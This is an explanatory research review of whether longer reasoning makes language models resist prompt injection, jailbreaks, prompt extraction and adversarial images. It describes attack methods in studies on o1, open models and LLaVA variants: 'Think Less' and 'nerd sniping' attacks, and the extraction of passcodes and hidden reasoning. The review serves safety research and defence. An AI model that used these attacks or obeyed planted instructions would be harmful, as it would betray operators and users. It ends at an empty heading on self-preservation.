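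More reasoning also improved o1-v's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same images, so part of the gain may come from better image recognition in general. The researchers used special prompts to focus the model on robustness only in the image tests, and they did not publish the wording. McDonald and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps little here because a model needs some robustness to altered images before it can reason usefully about them.

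### Four conditions for safe behavior

Zaremba and colleagues limit their claim by listing four conditions that a model has to meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its context into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. Safety rules exist that say what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows these rules, because they are in its prompt or because it learned them in training.
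4. It can apply the rules to a particular case, including cases unlike those it saw in training, which is what attackers tend to supply.

They claim that reasoning helps with the fourth condition but don't regard it as a complete solution to it. Their study does not address the first three.

The arithmetic task meets the first three conditions by design. Tags separate the attacker's text from the rest, and a one-sentence rule in the prompt covers the whole situation. The model only has to apply the rule, so it makes sense that reasoning had such a large effect. An email assistant has a much harder task. If its user asks it to deal with whatever a colleague has requested, the colleague's message contains both data and legitimate instructions, and no tags separate the two. Longer reasoning might help the assistant tell them apart, but the o1 experiments don't test that.

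### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to reduce it. Zaremba and colleagues tested such an attack, which they call "Think Less". They took a many-shot attack with 64 examples and added a prompt that human testers had found. On o1-mini, this considerably reduced the compute spent on reasoning and succeeded more often than the ordinary many-shot attack. It had much less effect on o1-preview. They note that a developer could detect the attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

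Under attack, reasoning length depends on the attacker as well as on the factors described earlier: model size, RL and the requested budget. For most of the other attacks, the researchers found that the compute used for reasoning did not change much, and sometimes it increased.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model used the most compute than on cases with median compute. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could try to cause this, which they call "nerd sniping". The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, because a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Still, the benefit of reasoning holds on average across requested levels and not for each individual response.

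### What the design can and can't show

The study's main strength is that it varies reasoning length within one model. Parameter count and RL compute are the same at both ends of each grid, so neither can explain the drop in attack success. This isolates the effect of reasoning length much better than comparing o1 with a later model would.

It is less clear how the researchers varied the reasoning. They write that they requested more reasoning effort and let the models use more compute, but they don't describe the mechanism. Wu and colleagues, who ran similar tests on open models, criticize the paper for this. In a short post about the paper, also titled *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its control over the models' use of compute was imperfect.

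The horizontal axis matters most for the attacking program, where the paper's plots show the compute the model used over a whole run. A run ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. Suppose every response takes 1,000 reasoning tokens. A run uses 2,000 tokens if the attacker succeeds on the second attempt and 25,000 if all 25 attempts fail. The runs with the most compute would then be mostly failures for the attacker, even though reasoning length had no effect. It is unclear from the paper whether runs were grouped by the compute requested or the compute used. If they were grouped by compute used, these plots exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. The many-shot and web-page experiments don't have this problem, because each trial is a single response.

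The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the soft-token attacks or inspect the reasoning. "No adversarial training" applies only to the tasks in the study. OpenAI had already given these models safety training, and the printed response to the 22 examples begins with a reminder that the answer has to comply with OpenAI's policies. A model that had never learned to consult rules while reasoning might gain less from reasoning longer.

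Zaremba and colleagues contrast their result with the effect of model size. They cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models pretrained with more compute tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, and Howe and colleagues, who found that larger models were somewhat more robust, but not reliably so. These findings are relevant, but they come from other models and attacks. The o1 study did not isolate the effect of size, because o1-preview and o1-mini may also differ in their training.

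### Later evidence

Work since January 2025 has confirmed the direction of the result more often than its size. Wu and colleagues found similar gains against prompt injection in open models when they judged only the final answer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on harmful requests whose purpose the model has to piece together from a long text. Its rate of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then 76% as reasoning effort increased, mostly because it recognized the harmful purpose more often. Reasoning clearly helps on this misuse task, probably because noticing the harm is harder than deciding whether the rules forbid it. The gains look much smaller against attackers who adapt. In a large public competition to break AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reasoning made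 Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and made a negligible difference to o3-mini. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, from low to high effort reduced prompt-injection success from 19.4% to 17.6% with one attempt and from 48.4% to 43.6% with ten. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found that planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of realistic agent runs on average across 19 models, but they did not vary the reasoning length of any one model.

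## Hidden and visible reasoning in open models under attack

Zaremba and colleagues judged their attacks on the o1 models by the final answer. An outside attacker normally sees only that answer, because OpenAI hides the full reasoning. Many open models show their reasoning. Wu and colleagues attacked 12 of them and scored the answers and the reasoning separately. As the models reasoned longer, their answers became safer or stayed about as safe, but their reasoning became less safe.

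### Three tests on twelve models

The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the smallest one the paper lists has 8 billion. They include Alibaba's Qwen3 models and its earlier QwQ-32B, two Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft, several Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and two of those with extra safety training. The paper used budget forcing to vary the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

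To test prompt injection, Wu and colleagues drew 500 prompts from a dataset called SEP. Each contains a task, some data to use for it, and an unrelated question planted in the data. In one, the task is to explain the legal implications of a US accounting law, and the passage about the law ends with the question of what a book is mostly made of. A safe model ignores the planted question. Each planted question has a known short answer, called a witness ("paper" in this case), which shows up if the model has answered it.

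The prompt extraction test uses 570 examples from Tensor Trust, an online game built around such attacks. Each example pairs a system prompt containing a secret passcode with a user message designed to extract the passcode. The model fails if it discloses the exact passcode. The third test uses 450 harmful requests in 45 categories from SORRY-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the model refused.

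The prompts in the first two tests also included rules, either to take instructions only from the task description or to put the system prompt above the user's message and keep secrets private. The harmful requests had no added rules.

| Test | Share of safe final answers, 100 to 16,000 tokens | Share of safe reasoning texts, 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to under 20% |
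| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by about 60 points |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Models generally: down by 20 to 40 points |

The examples in the two columns come from different models, but the averages over all 12 models move in the same directions. With around 500 prompts per test, the standard error of a score is about 2 points, so sampling noise can't explain the larger changes.

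### Scores on the final answer

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains on injection and extraction mainly to the written rules, which a model can recognize and apply if it has enough room to reason. They suggest, as the o1 study does, that harmful requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to settle. A simpler explanation is the lack of rules, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two because the harmful requests were also the only prompts without rules. Repeating the harmful-request test with a written policy in the prompt would help to tell them apart.

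The flat result on harmful requests also doesn't hold in every test. The gain that *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports for gpt-oss-20b also appeared in the larger gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 92% at high. The prompts in that test hid their harmful purpose, whereas most SORRY-Bench requests are explicit. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models responded more safely than usual when experimenters removed, shortened or extended their reasoning.

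A model can also score well on extraction by refusing too much. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Leaky Thoughts*. They gave models a synthetic user's profile and asked for one item from it in situations such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, where sharing the item was sometimes appropriate. They then used budget forcing to lengthen the reasoning of three open models from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The answers became about 10 points more private on average, but two of the models also shared less of the information they were supposed to share, by 7.8 and 3.5 points. The third barely changed on this measure. Some of the gain in privacy therefore came from general caution. Wu and colleagues don't report a comparable check, so it is unclear how much of QwQ-32B's improvement on extraction came from better judgment.

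### Scores on the reasoning text

Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning by looking for unsafe content in it, ignoring the final answer. This is a strict test for prompt injection. A model might write that the passage asks what a book is made of, that the answer is paper, and that it should ignore the question. If the scorer searches for the witness, "paper", the model's reasoning fails and its answer passes, although the model did what its user wanted. A long text about accounting law might also mention paper for unrelated reasons.

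The extraction score has fewer problems of this kind, because a passcode rarely appears by accident and anyone who reads it can use it. Harmful requests are the hardest to score. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which flag unsafe text, and found that they were much worse at judging reasoning than prompts or final answers. One reason is that a sentence's role can depend on what follows it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled "This activity is illegal" as a real warning when a refusal followed and as an empty disclaimer when the model went on to help. An automatic judge might therefore mistake a model's discussion of a danger for assistance with it. Such mistakes would probably be more common in longer text, so they could account for part of the 20-to-40-point decline.

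Reading only the reasoning can also make a model look too safe. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes cases in which fairly harmless reasoning about a fictional game led to an answer with usable harmful instructions. It also describes cases in which the reasoning explored dangerous details before the model refused, which a score on the answer alone misses.

### A lower bound on leakage

Wu and colleagues give a short argument for why visible reasoning should become less safe with length. Let $M$ be the set of tokens that count as a leak, such as a passcode, and let $E_L$ be the event that at least one of them appears in the first $L$ tokens. A run that has leaked by token 100 has also leaked by token 101, so

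$$\Pr[E_L] \le \Pr[E_{L+1}]$$

This requires no assumption about the model. The second part assumes that, whatever the model has written so far, the next token is a leak with probability at least $p$. The chance that one token is safe is then at most $1-p$, and the chance that $L$ tokens in a row are safe is at most $(1-p)^L$. Therefore

$$\Pr[E_L] \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

The tokens don't have to be independent, because the assumption covers every possible earlier text. The bound depends heavily on $p$:

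| Minimum risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 80% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 15% |

With a risk of one in ten thousand, a leak is unlikely in short reasoning but likely in very long reasoning.

The first inequality limits what the experiment can show. When budget forcing cuts off a model's reasoning at 100 tokens, the model would have written the same tokens at the start of a longer run. If a scorer searches the reasoning for a passcode or a witness, the share of safe texts can't rise with the budget, except through sampling noise. The scoring therefore determined the direction of the trend on injection and extraction, and only its size is an empirical finding. The decline on harmful requests is more informative, because a judge who reads a whole text could rate a longer one safer if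 it ended in a firm refusal. Final answers could also become safer as the budget grows, because the model writes a new answer at each budget.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the short reasoning isn't the beginning of the long one, for instance if a requested budget changes how the model reasons from its first sentence. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) counted personal data that reappeared anywhere in the output of six model families, and found that a larger reasoning budget raised leakage in some and lowered it in others.

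### Does every token carry a minimum risk?

The assumption behind the second inequality is true in a narrow sense. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so any token could appear unless the sampling procedure removes the least likely ones. But this probability might be one in a billion, in which case the bound guarantees only a 0.0016% chance of a leak over 16,000 tokens. The bound is useful only if the minimum risk per token is much higher, and Wu and colleagues did not measure it.

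Their results suggest that the risk is much higher at the start of a reasoning text than later. About 10% of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning texts failed the injection test within 100 tokens, an average risk of about 0.001 per token. If that rate held, only about 5 texts in 100 million would still be safe after 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues put the share that remained safe at under 20%. If it was close to 20%, the average risk over the whole text was about 0.0001 per token, a tenth of the risk at the start. Differences between prompts could also produce this drop, because texts from the riskiest prompts would fail early and leave the safer ones.

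The study by Green and colleagues allows a second check. Without a forced budget, the three models wrote about 350 tokens of reasoning on average, and roughly 54% of their reasoning texts contained private data. A constant risk per token would then predict private data in about 32% of texts at 175 tokens and 90% at 1,050, an increase of 58 points. The measured increase was about 12 points. (The 54% comes from the full set of prompts and the budget experiment from a sample of them, so the comparison is rough.)

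Their explanation for the leaks fits this result. They labelled 100 reasoning texts that contained private data, and in 74.8% of cases the model had recalled the single item it was asked about. Asked for the user's age, for example, it wrote down the age while restating the request. This tends to happen early, so by the time the reasoning grows long, the age has usually already leaked.

Leaks of passwords in ordinary output also cluster at the start. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) recorded where Qwen3-4B disclosed a password in continuations of up to 64 tokens. Before any further training, the model did so in 388 of 8,064 continuations, 218 of them at the first token. If all positions were equally risky, only about six would have occurred there. After fine-tuning, the model disclosed no passwords in another 8,064 continuations. This doesn't show that long outputs are safe, because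 even if the samples were independent, zero disclosures would be compatible with a risk of about 6 in a million per token, or about 9% over 16,000 tokens.

Harmful content seems to build up differently. Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful reasoning texts produced by open models. The models often reasoned their way out of refusing or assumed that the user meant well, and then broke the harmful task into steps. Some did this gradually and others abruptly. Either way, the risk at each token depends on what the model has already written, and rises sharply once the model has decided to help. The dataset contains only texts with harmful content, so it can't show how often this happens.

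A better model of the risk might count decisions instead of tokens. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue something similar about factual errors in long outputs. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens matter much for whether a text stays correct, and suggest that the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text. They base this on other researchers' results and have not fitted their formula to data. If leaks work the same way, a model with ten opportunities to write out a passcode, each with a 5% risk, would leak about 40% of the time whether it reasons for 1,000 tokens or 16,000.

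On this account, the way an experimenter lengthens the reasoning matters. Each "Wait" that budget forcing appends prompts the model to reconsider its decision, which gives it another opportunity to leak. A model that reasoned for 16,000 tokens on its own because the problem was hard might have fewer such opportunities.

### When unsafe reasoning matters

Wu and colleagues caution that a lower score on the reasoning doesn't always mean a practical danger, because it depends on what the attacker wants:

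- With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. If the model considers the planted instruction and then ignores it, the attack has failed, so the steepest decline in their results is the least worrying.
- With prompt extraction, the attacker wants the information itself. A passcode in visible reasoning is a complete breach, however careful the answer is.
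- With harmful requests, the danger depends on the detail. Reasoning that sets out usable instructions helps the attacker even if the model then refuses, whereas reasoning that only names the danger does not.

Developers can remove much of this risk by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly do. But in a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Reasoning can also leak without an attacker. Green and colleagues found that open models continued reasoning inside the final answer in 5.55% of outputs, sometimes including data they had just decided to withhold. And if a model can call tools while it reasons, hiding the reasoning does not stop a harmful call from taking effect.

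### Opposite trends in the same models

The budget experiment by Green and colleagues suggests that the opposite trends in answers and reasoning don't come from a difference between models, although the examples in the table compare QwQ-32B's answers with R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning. In that experiment, the same three models, on the same prompts and at the same budgets, gave answers that were about 10 points more private and reasoning that was about 12 points more likely to contain private data.

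Switching reasoning on can have the same effect as lengthening it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would withhold information from users who lacked a password. Google's Gemini 2.5 models disclosed it in at most 0.2% of their answers to plain requests, but the study found that reasoning traces frequently contained confidential information. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested open models that held several people's records and were told not to disclose one person's data to another. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies disclosed protected data only in the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks.

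Reasoning can raise both scores. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, leaked in 79% of its answers with reasoning on and 69% with it off. Qwen3 8B's answers leaked less with reasoning, 42% of the time compared with 55% without it, but 65% of its replies leaked somewhere when the reasoning was counted too. Reasoning therefore made Qwen3 8B 13 points safer for an operator who hides the reasoning and 10 points less safe for one who displays it.

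## Why extra reasoning helps some models resist attack and not others

Longer reasoning almost stopped attacks on o1's arithmetic from succeeding, but with Attack-Bard's altered images, it only lowered the attack success rate against o1-v from 46% to 39%. To explain the difference, McDonald and colleagues proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), under which extra compute at answering time protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data.

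The argument is that extra compute helps a model apply the rule it is supposed to follow. A developer may write the rule in the prompt, as with the marked passages in the arithmetic test, or the model may have learned it in training, as with the expectation that slight changes to a photograph shouldn't change its label. But a model may stop following instructions reliably on inputs unlike those in its training. McDonald and colleagues argue that it can still handle such inputs if it has trained on the parts of the task separately. For example, a model that has trained on altered images and on following instructions may be able to obey a new rule about altered images. Researchers call this compositional generalization.

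One demonstration keeps the reasoning model the same and changes only the description it gets of the picture. Three image-reading models described each Attack-Bard picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone, with low or high reasoning effort. One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. A model without adversarial training described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both efforts. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. Across the dataset, higher effort didn't improve Claude's accuracy on descriptions from the model without adversarial training, because reasoning can't restore information missing from the description.

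If $A$ is the amount of adversarial training, $L$ the reasoning length and $S$ a safety score, RICH predicts that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial L}\right) > 0$$

Two models of the same size and with the same RL could respond differently to longer reasoning because their developers trained them on different attacks.

### Models with low, medium and high adversarial training

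Most of the experiments use three open models from the LLaVA family, each joining an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into vectors) to a language model. An attacker may change each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most $\varepsilon$. A limit of 64/255 allows changes of up to about a quarter of the full range.

- **LLaVA-v1.5** had no adversarial training.
- **FARE-LLaVA-v1.5** has an image encoder that its developers fine-tuned on altered images, with a limit of 2/255.
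- **Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5** trained on altered images twice, when its developers pretrained the image encoder on web-scale data and again when they taught the model to follow instructions about images. The limit was 8/255.

On a test of questions about altered images, LLaVA scored 0%, FARE 31% and Delta2 59.5%. The three models also differ in ways other than the amount of adversarial training, since separate teams built them with different recipes. (Two of the RICH researchers helped to build Delta2.)

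### A written rule against text in a picture

The first experiment used a photograph of baseball players with an added sentence that insults the user and refuses to answer any more. An attacker with access to the model's weights altered the pixels step by step, within a limit of 16/255, to make the model repeat that sentence. McDonald and colleagues asked each model to describe the image, with or without a rule to describe only the parts that weren't text. They also wrote the beginning of the response, a correct description of the players, so the model could obey the rule by stopping there.

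They measured robustness by the attacker's loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{attacker's sentence})$$

A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the sentence.

| Model | Step 100, no rule | Step 100, rule | Step 300, no rule | Step 300, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

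The rule made LLaVA easier to attack. It helped FARE a little at step 100, but this gain disappeared by step 300. Delta2's gain of about 8 lasted to the end and is much larger than the variation between runs. Each figure averages only two runs, so the smaller differences are not reliable.

Without the prewritten description, the rule added no robustness to any of the models. When McDonald and colleagues replaced the description with the same number of random tokens, the rule raised Delta2's loss at step 100 only from 11.4 to 12.5. They take this as support for RICH, because random tokens don't fit the rule and so give the model no easy way to obey it. But the rule protected Delta2 only when someone else had already written a response that followed it, whereas a deployed assistant has to write its own. The experiment also adds a rule to the prompt rather than lengthening the model's reasoning,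 so it doesn't measure the effect of longer reasoning.

### Repeating the rule

The second experiment increased compute by repeating part of the prompt. The models had to name the color, shape or texture of an object in one word, while the attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. In the paper's example, the model must name the color of a soccer ball. If the image conflicts with the accompanying text, it must trust the text, which describes a red soccer ball sitting in the grass. McDonald and colleagues repeated that sentence up to five times and counted the steps the attacker needed, stopping at 100. The figures below are averages over four images and three properties.

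| Model and limit | No rule | Sentence once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At the larger limit, Delta2 gained about 38 steps and the other models fewer than 3. Delta2's proportional gain was also far larger, so its higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. As RICH predicts, FARE gained more steps at the smaller limit, which is closer to the alterations in its training. However, the standard errors of FARE's figures at that limit are about 7 steps, and its proportional gains at the two limits were similar (45% and 37%). The attacker never succeeded against Delta2 at the smaller limit, so the experiment could not measure a gain for Delta2 there.

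In a repeat with a slightly different prompt, Delta2 went from 13.8 steps to 61.1 at the larger limit, while LLaVA gained 3.3 steps and FARE gained 0.9. There is good evidence that Delta2 benefits more than the other models, but not that FARE benefits more than LLaVA at this limit.

About two thirds of Delta2's gain in the table came from the first appearance of the sentence, which in the color example contains the correct answer. Repeating the sentence adds inference-time compute because the model processes more tokens, but it has little to do with reasoning length because the model writes no intermediate steps. McDonald and colleagues note as an advantage that a longer prompt produces no reasoning text that could leak information.

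They also tried repeating random tokens, on one image and one property. Delta2 rose unevenly from 15.5 steps with no random tokens to 27.5 with five repeats, while LLaVA and FARE didn't gain. So some of the benefit may come from the extra tokens themselves, although the relevant sentence helped much more.

The altered images also differed between the two models. The changes made to fool LLaVA looked something like noise, and the ball stayed round. To get Delta2 to answer "cube", the attacker had to turn the ball into something like a cube, and adding the rule made the cube more convincing. McDonald and colleagues see this as evidence that Delta2 weighs the rule against what is in the picture. The cube-like images also make the measure harder to interpret, because a model that calls such an object a cube may not be making a mistake.

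### Step-by-step reasoning on Attack-Bard

For the comparison closest to the o1-v test, the researchers reused the 200 Attack-Bard images. The models either answered immediately in at most 5 tokens or described the image first in at most 500 tokens. The alterations to the images were not tuned against the models being tested, so the attack is weaker than in the earlier experiments. The table shows the percentage of images each model labelled correctly.

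| Model | Original images, direct | Original images, reasoning | Altered images, direct | Altered images, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

McDonald and colleagues report a benefit on altered images only for FARE and Delta2, using a significance threshold of 0.01. This threshold makes the contrast with LLaVA look sharper than it is. The gain from reasoning was 13 altered images for LLaVA (p = 0.04), 19 for FARE and 22 for Delta2. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 6 or 7 images on each gain, so no two models' gains differ by more than about one standard error of the difference.

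A better argument comes from comparing each model's results on original and altered images. Reasoning helped LLaVA, Llama and Qwen, which had no adversarial training, by 4.5 to 6 points less on altered images than on original ones. It helped FARE and Delta2 about as much on both. Each of these differences is uncertain, but all five are in the direction RICH predicts.

### Model size

McDonald and colleagues included the two large models, Llama (90 billion parameters) and Qwen (72 billion), to check whether size or the amount of training data could explain the results. Reasoning did not significantly improve either model's accuracy on altered images, and both scored well below the smaller LLaVA models. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the large models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the LLaVA models among 30. The researchers gave the large models the harder task to bring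 accuracy on the original images to a similar level.

Size alone didn't produce the benefit. The experiment can't show whether size would increase the benefit in an adversarially trained model, because it included no large one. There is some reason to expect that it would. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study of text classification, found that larger models learn from fewer examples in adversarial training. If RICH is right, a larger model could then gain more from reasoning after the same amount of adversarial training, and an experiment that compared only undefended models would miss this.

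*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) also gives more weight to training than to size in image-reading models. Malik found that the critical factor in strong robustness was large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text together, rather than the scale of image-only training.

### The same model before and after adversarial training

The cleanest test uses InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an image-reading model that its developers trained with RL to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to make it write a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands, before labelling each Attack-Bard image. The extra reasoning added little robustness. They then fine-tuned the model's image encoder on altered images, using FARE's method, and repeated the test. This time, the same extra reasoning significantly improved accuracy on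 altered images.

Both sides of this comparison have the same parameter count and RL training, and budget forcing equalizes their reasoning length, so none of the three can explain the change. The researchers ran each evaluation 30 times, which reduces the noise from the model's random sampling but not from having only 200 images.

More robust models do not always gain more from longer reasoning. The researchers trained several versions of the encoder with different limits on how much the images could be altered. The version with a limit of 4/255 was among the more accurate on altered images with a single reasoning token, but its accuracy rose less with longer reasoning. They suggest that the training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could have added. Versions that kept their accuracy on ordinary images all improved with longer reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to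 depend on how much of its ordinary ability the model keeps after training, as well as on its initial robustness.

### What RL contributes

The LLaVA models had no RL training for reasoning, yet one of them, Delta2, labelled 11 percentage points more of the altered images correctly when it reasoned first. InternVL had RL training for reasoning but gained little from extra reasoning until its encoder was changed. So a model can benefit from extra compute without RL, and RL doesn't guarantee that benefit, although reasoning models usually combine the two.

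The experiments don't measure how much RL adds. Measuring this would require the comparison of saved copies described for Model B, using a model whose encoder is robust.

### Does the hypothesis hold for text?

McDonald and colleagues state the hypothesis for attacked data in general, but they tested it only on images. They published the work at ICLR in 2026, and no direct test on text seems to have appeared since.

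Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token attacks are hard to reconcile with RICH. The optimized vectors could grow more than 1,000 times larger than those of ordinary words, which makes them very unlike o1's training data, yet they found that longer reasoning usually helped on arithmetic. One possible explanation is that the sum and the rule remained in ordinary words, while the strange vectors sat in a marked passage that the model could ignore. In Attack-Bard, by contrast, the alterations cover the picture that the model has to identify. On this reading, similarity to the training data matters only when the attack damages information that the model needs.

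Text also lacks a measure of similarity like $\varepsilon$. Without one, RICH is hard to refute, because someone could explain any failure by saying that the attack was unlike the training data. For example, the attacks in *Climbing the Hill* come from a language model that learned through RL to break GPT models, and higher reasoning effort reduced their overall success only slightly. On GitHub tasks, success with one attempt was 30.6% at low effort and 31.4% at high. RICH would fit this result if the attacks were unlike those in the model's safety training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they were.

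*RAPO* (2026) offers indirect evidence from jailbreaks. It split the reasoning of several models into sentences and counted the tokens in those about safety. Safety took up a larger share of the reasoning in responses that refused the harmful request than in those that complied, and this share fell as the attacks became more complex. If complex attacks are less familiar, the decline roughly fits RICH, since the model would have more trouble connecting the request with its rules. But a response that is going to refuse tends to discuss safety more anyway, so the larger share may be a result of the decision to refuse and not its cause.

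*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether longer thinking helps a model resist manipulation or whether an attack steers the reasoning towards harm near its start. RICH could be tested directly by fine-tuning one text model on a known family of jailbreaks to several levels of resistance, then attacking each version at several reasoning lengths with jailbreaks from inside and outside that family. If RICH is right, longer reasoning should help most against the familiar family, and this advantage should grow with the amount of fine-tuning.

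## Longer reasoning, distraction and stated self-preservation

Longer reasoning can make a model do worse even when nobody is attacking it. Gema and colleagues designed tasks to find such cases and ran them on nine reasoning models from 2025: three Claude models, three OpenAI o-series models, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Their main tasks have little to do with safety, but the failures suggest how longer reasoning can go wrong.

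### Irrelevant details in easy questions

In the simplest task, the researchers told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. They inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question. These were either mathematical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy on the mathematical version fell to between 85% and 90%, both when the researchers requested larger reasoning budgets (the controlled setup) and when they ranked its responses to each question by length (the natural setup). With code as the distractor, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1 fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but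 only in the natural setup. In that setup, an early mistake could have caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so R1's large drop is weaker evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy than Claude's smaller one.

The Claude models also got worse with longer reasoning on the mathematical version when they were told they didn't need to use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token can't be the whole explanation.

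In their reasoning texts, the models noticed the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors and answered incorrectly. They tried to use all the information in the prompt, which is a good habit for most exam problems. Distractors about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy lowered accuracy by about 2 points at most, and ordinary arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences showed almost no trend. The failure seems to require a trivial question surrounded by material that looks like part of a harder calculation.

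A model that gets worse with longer reasoning can still outscore one that improves. In the controlled setup with code distractors, the o-series models improved as they reasoned longer, but they still scored below Claude Opus 4 after its decline.

In the o1 study, longer reasoning helped models ignore an attacker's text, but the prompt marked that text and gave a rule for handling it. The counting questions do not identify the distractors. Longer reasoning may help a model apply a rule about what to ignore but hurt when the model must work out what is relevant. Adding such a rule to the counting questions would test this.

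### Familiar puzzles and plausible guesses

Gema and colleagues suspected that some models were responding to how a question looked. They wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes, such as one that gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with longer reasoning, often noting the resemblance and then applying the famous problem's complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better with more distractors, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognize. The researchers could not check this explanation because o3's reasoning is hidden.

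A third task asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little, and its predictions became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend.

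Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades to the prompt removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. The models used the examples to find students similar to the one in question. Longer reasoning seems to do the most harm when a model has no evidence to check a plausible idea against.

On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for all nine models in the natural setup. In the shortest responses, the models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. The token limit does not explain the errors, because filling in the largest grid without mistakes takes about 6,400 tokens and the limit was 16,000.

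Newer models can also fail tasks they had previously solved when they reason more. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 76 of 89 agent tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. This difference could easily be chance, but similar reversals recurred across models and benchmarks.

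### Answers about being switched off

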